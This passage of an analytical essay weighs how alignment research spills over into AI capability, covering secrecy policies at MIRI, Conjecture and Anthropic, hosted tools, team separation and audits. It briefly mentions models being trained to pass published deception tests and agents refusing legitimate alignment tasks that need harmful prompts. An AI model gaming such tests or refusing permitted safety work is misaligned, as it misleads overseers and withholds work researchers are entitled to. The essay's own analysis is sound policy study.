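Chen and colleagues' results cannot be compared directly with Epoch's, because Chen and colleagues counted any improvement on familiar problems as success, while Epoch checked whether agents could match a new human invention. A fair test would give the same agents alignment and capability tasks with the same target models, computing time and access to literature. Scores on both kinds of task should be about equally noisy and leave similar room for improvement. Human experts should be able to revise their ideas after seeing results, as the agents can. Some tasks of each kind should have no visible score, and experts should judge the finished work without knowing who did it.

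The compute multiplier would help compare safety and capability gains, which lack a common unit. If an agent needs half as much computation as an expert on alignment tasks and a third as much on capability tasks, its multipliers are 2 and 3, so it favours capability by a factor of 1.5. Researchers should also record any capability gains from the alignment methods, instead of only ruling out losses.

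Such a test would need many tasks. The eight in *TasteVal* left an uncertainty of nearly a factor of two in either direction. If results varied as much in a new study, two sets of eight tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 2.6 times or more. Detecting a difference of 1.5 times would take about 44 tasks of each kind. Jaffe and Sherburn's expert attempts cost an average of $9,123, so two attempts at each of the 88 tasks would cost about $1.6 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford.

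Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track progress in automating safety and capability research separately, starting with agent evaluations and staff surveys. Randomised trials that compare people with AI systems would take more work. Existing company figures don't replace these measurements. OpenAI, for example, reports that recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but this measures human effort, not how much agents helped.

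These tests would also have to count refusals in their results. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated these refusals as missing data. Alignment researchers often need harmful prompts to test a model's defences. If safeguards against misuse make agents refuse that work more often than ordinary capability work, agents will help alignment research less than their skills would allow, unless developers give trusted safety researchers wider access.

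## Attempts to restrict research results to safety uses

Chen and colleagues released the code for their automated alignment researchers, though they could have kept it private. When a technique would help both safety and capability, restricting it to safety uses depends on whether the people who have it can limit how it is used. Researchers have tried to do this by choosing safer topics, publishing less, controlling access to their tools and keeping safety staff apart from training staff.

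Some of these efforts concern optimisation in the narrow sense. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, withheld work on alternatives to gradient descent, and the AI company Conjecture wrote rules about techniques for training networks faster. The other evidence concerns training methods in the wide sense.

### Choosing safer topics

The simplest way to keep a result from capability developers is not to produce it. Casper thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan also collected, thinks choosing what to work on matters more than deciding whether to publish. He suggests asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models.

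Restricting a result to safety uses requires predicting how other people will use it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Hobbhahn and Chan rated probes and other detection methods as less risky than basic insights into how networks work, because detection methods usually don't lead to major changes in architecture or training. By 2026, Prasad and colleagues had used probes in training, to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that probing is also the basis of representation engineering, in which developers change a model's behaviour by inserting particular representations into its activations.

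The rating was still partly right. Prasad and colleagues' probes reduced the compute needed for one kind of reward but did not lead to a better architecture. The discovery of induction heads, a more basic finding, influenced the H3 architecture. These few cases fit the view that probes carry less risk than basic insights, but they also show that probes are useful for training.

Funders can also steer research. One call for AI safety proposals excluded work that improves safety mainly by raising standard performance scores. A critic pointed out that this rule would still allow a project whose tools or insights were more useful for improving capabilities than for improving safety.

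Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on robustness and on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. They expect such work to give people less fine-grained control over a model's behaviour than RLHF does. They are worried that people will misuse well-aligned AI, not that AI will advance faster, so the research they favour could still have spillover, for example because making a model more robust also makes it a more reliable product.

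### Publishing in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", sharing risky findings with a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk ones widely. They describe four ways to share a finding, from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document, a post on an alignment forum, a public preprint and a conference paper. Forum readers are more likely than conference audiences to care about alignment. But a forum post can reach far more people than its author expected, as happened when a social media thread about one of Nanda's studies spread among academics.

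Researchers can widen an audience later but cannot shrink it, because people keep copies and remember methods. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose a finding has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 60 units of harm. Publishing it now has an expected value of 9 − 6, or 3. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a fifth. If researchers would learn in that time which kind of finding it is, and publish only if it is beneficial, waiting is worth 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. If they would learn nothing, publishing after the year is worth only 7.2 − 6, or 1.2.

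A small private group may learn little about the uses of a basic insight by waiting, since the wider field often has to work out those uses. The group could look for them itself, but it would then be doing capability research.

### Closed networks

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposes a network of researchers from several organisations who share findings freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares accepts that sharing insights less widely slows research, and thought in 2023 that closing the field would hinder its growth. In a comment for Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, Soares described a closed community as something to create with "magic coordination powers".

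Others have struggled to say how such a network would work. One researcher favoured sharing results only within trusted groups but, when asked for details, explained that this mostly meant keeping them within a single research group. The researcher also suggested a website where authors would choose their readers, who would sign legal documents agreeing not to use the work to advance AI capabilities without permission. However, the researcher could not picture the website succeeding.

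Larger groups are also worse at keeping secrets. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* illustrates this with a calculation. If each of n people independently has a probability p of keeping a secret, the probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ. Conjecture gave the figures for 30 people, and the table adds two other group sizes.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 30 people | 100 people |
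|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% | Under 0.01% |

A leak to one uninterested friend matters less than a leak to a competitor, so the table overstates the danger of some leaks. Even so, a network of 100 very reliable people would probably leak at least one secret.

### MIRI and Conjecture

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its results inside the institute unless staff decided to release them. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to concerns about openness. The withheld work included a search for new foundations for optimisation, intended to be easier to understand and align than gradient descent rather than to make training faster.

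Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, used two comparisons to explain why such work might still help capability. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It guards against errors but doesn't speed up calculations. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so publishing insights like it might do harm. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind an insight would be. The danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, because capability researchers would have little time to build on MIRI's ideas.

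Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment, fundraising and getting outside feedback substantially harder, but to speed up its work significantly overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress in this research, and Soares wrote that it had ["largely failed"]. By 2024, MIRI had made public communication and policy change its top priority. The research failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because the same ideas might have failed if they had been published. It also leaves the main purpose of the secrecy policy untested, since capability developers have little reason to want results that don't work.

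Conjecture's policy, introduced in 2022, classified projects as secret, private or public, and required any new project that might conceivably lead to capability progress to start as secret. A secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it, and its members could tell colleagues only that they were working on something secret. Private information could be made public only if all members of the project agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approved. Conjecture would dismiss anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior leaders.

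All five of Conjecture's examples of dangerous information concerned training networks faster. One was the company's interest in an already published training technique, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique. The rules were meant to prevent accidental leaks, not to stop spies. One reader objected that the rules described a process but left project leaders and a single coordinator to decide what was dangerous. Conjecture planned to review the policy at quarterly meetings of its own staff. The published document describes only the rules, not the findings of any review, which could have shown whether the rules worked.

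### Case-by-case review at Anthropic

Anthropic has described a less restrictive approach. It treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and uses a formal review for difficult cases. It has published a great deal, including the findings on induction heads and outliers that other researchers later used to design H3 and the Outlier-Safe recipe.

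This record is consistent with a policy of accepting some spillover in return for a larger safety benefit. But outsiders see only the papers that Anthropic released, and the public record might look much the same whether it withheld one paper in a hundred or one in three.

### Independent rediscovery

Even perfect secrecy works only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose that each year a finding has a 10% chance of leaking and a 30% chance of being discovered independently. The chance that it is still secret after three years is (0.9 × 0.7)³, or 25%. Preventing every leak would raise this only to 34%. Secrecy is therefore most useful for findings that others are unlikely to make soon.

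The cases in which interpretability research influenced capability do not look like such findings. Researchers outside interpretability had already found the outliers and could have found the recall gap. However, Owen and Bye's experiment gives some evidence that withholding a new method could keep AI agents from matching it for a while, because neither of their agents could match a human training method that it had not seen. A competitor's human researchers might do better.

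People who intend to keep a research result secret may still reveal it without realizing. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, an online essay about information that becomes dangerous as it spreads, points out that a secret can influence the research of someone who has heard it. That person may later work out the same idea, believe they reached it independently and feel free to share it.

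Soares acknowledged in 2018 that the longer MIRI waited to release a finding, the more likely it was that others would waste time rediscovering it.

### Licences and hosted tools

A researcher could publish a technique under a licence that allows only safety uses. Copyright protects code and text but not the method they describe, so a competitor could read the paper and write new code. A patent can cover a method, but the applicant has to describe it publicly. In either case the owner would have to discover any violation, which is difficult when companies train models on private computers. Confidentiality agreements avoid publication, but they bind only the people who sign them.

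Licensing data has similar limits. If a dataset's owner withdraws it, developers can keep the models they have already trained on it, and the owner may not know that they used it. Other researchers were still using OpenAI's step labels three years after OpenAI released them.

A hosted tool gives its owner more control, because customers send requests to the owner's computers and never receive the tool itself. Before releasing Ember, its hosted interpretability tool, Goodfire removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered what users entered and what the models produced, and let safety researchers apply for access to the removed features. These measures are aimed at harmful outputs, and would not stop a customer from using Ember to study how a model solves maths problems and then training a better one. Goodfire has little reason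 to forbid this, because it wants to use interpretability to improve training too.

How much a hosted tool can restrict its users also depends on what access they have to models. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain, anyone who can use a model can try to jailbreak it, but applying RLHF requires permission to train it further, and representation engineering requires access to its activations. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore reserve some techniques for its own staff. Once it releases the weights, anyone with enough computing power can use all of these techniques. Probes need so little training that users of an open model can train their own instead of relying on a hosted version.

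### Separating teams inside a company

An AI company could let its safety researchers use a technique while keeping it from the staff who train its models. This can't work for techniques such as RLHF and data filtering, which improve safety only if someone uses them in training. It makes more sense for tools that audit a finished model, which a company has another reason to keep from its training staff. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers might train models to pass published tests for deception, so they recommend keeping some tests in reserve.

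Audit results can leak information about a tool even if the training team has no access to it. Suppose the tool detects 80% of serious faults, and the team keeps changing and resubmitting a faulty model without removing the fault. If the tool's mistakes are independent across versions, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one passes, the team has selected a model with a fault that the tool missed.

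Safety and training teams also tend to share models, code and colleagues. The infrastructure OpenAI built for early RLHF, for instance, could support other projects. Conjecture tried to deal with this by restricting entire code repositories instead of individual ideas, because ideas are much harder to track. It also told staff to share secret information in conversation where possible, which means fewer written copies but leaves less for an auditor to examine.

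Shared goals are harder to remove. In an online discussion of Anthropic, one participant thought its interpretability team was probably under pressure to help with capabilities, while another expected the team to have almost complete freedom in choosing its research. The first then described a milder pressure, in which researchers want to impress the colleagues who are most excited by capability gains. Neither had inside evidence. A rule about access to code would not prevent this influence on which questions the safety team studies.

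### What outsiders could check

Most of these restrictions are easier to announce than to verify.

| Restriction | What outsiders can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Safer topics | Published papers and funding rules | Abandoned projects and later uses inside companies |
| Limited publication | The policy and the papers released | Withheld papers, private sharing and most leaks |
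| Licences and hosted tools | The terms and the functions on offer | What customers do with the results |
| Separate teams | Job titles and public statements | Shared code, data and advice |

The absence of a known breach is only weak evidence that a restriction has worked. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's training team has used a restricted technique, and a 20% chance that such a breach would become public. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 44%.

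Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, say it is very difficult to know which alignment methods companies have used, because they often keep their methods, data and models private. The paper recommends giving this information at least to independent auditors. It says the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and that lawmakers could extend this requirement. Such laws would not help against a developer outside their jurisdiction or a government that is itself misusing the technique.

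They also want standard tests of models' behaviour that work without the developer's cooperation. Such tests could show which topics a model refuses to discuss, but not whether a probe from the safety team contributed to the model's mathematical skill. To check that, an auditor would need training code, records of reward calculations and logs showing who used each internal tool. These records could reveal a breach, but they could not rule one out, since a researcher can learn an idea in one team and apply it in another.

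### The costs of restriction

Outside researchers find mistakes and run tests that the original researchers didn't. Outsiders ran the most direct test of whether Adam causes outliers, and Tang and colleagues' audit found side effects of persona steering. They could not have done this work if the original researchers had kept their results secret. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers explain their findings better and check them more carefully when they expect to publish.

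Restrictions also make it harder to join the field. Newcomers don't receive private documents, and academics need publications for their careers. Nanda wants a large interpretability field that includes academics who are excited about capabilities, and considers "do no harm" an unrealistic standard for it. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they imagine a single great insight. Interpretability also needs good software, which improves through thousands of small corrections by its users. A closed group could perhaps protect an insight without losing much, but it would have far fewer people to improve its software.

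If only one developer can use a safety method, it protects only that developer's models. O'Brien and colleagues published a description of their filtering method, so many companies could use it to reduce the risk from biological weapons. A closed network might also exclude the developers that most need a method. Another commenter on Soares's essay worried that restraint in sharing results would mean the fastest progress came from teams that share freely and expect alignment to take care of itself.

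### Dual-use assessments and the case against stopping

As a milder measure, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique would make it easier for irresponsible or malicious people to misuse AI. Papers could also assess spillover in this format, and might report the change in general capability scores, any saving in computation, and what access to a model the technique requires.

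Similar requirements have had disappointing results. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the impact statements submitted in 2020 to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that most authors discussed the effects of their work superficially and emphasised the benefits. The 2026 guidelines for ICML, another leading conference, still let many authors use a simple standard statement. Asking for measurements would make it harder to give empty answers, but authors can measure only the uses they have thought of.

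A frank assessment could even increase spillover. Explaining that a probe would provide a reward for programming that takes little compute would help a capability developer, and Conjecture treated much vaguer hints as dangerous. Authors could instead send sensitive parts to a confidential reviewer and publish only the measured scores, but readers would then have to trust the reviewer.

Ball and Hackemann consider whether alignment research should stop, because they think governments and companies are already using alignment techniques for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Training a model to refuse these prompts works the same way as training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

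They nevertheless oppose a halt. They cite reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, warn that models without safeguards would help criminals and terrorists, and expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision. They establish that a halt would do serious harm, but do not estimate whether it would exceed the harm from censorship. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise think alignment techniques may be worth using even if they inevitably increase misuse, depending on the size of each risk.

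If alignment researchers stopped work to prevent spillover, capability researchers would lose the benefit of that work but could continue their own. In the earlier model, a halt would delay five years of progress by only 96 days, even if each alignment researcher contributed half as much to capability as a capability researcher. The halt would be justified only if that delay were worth more than five years of alignment research.
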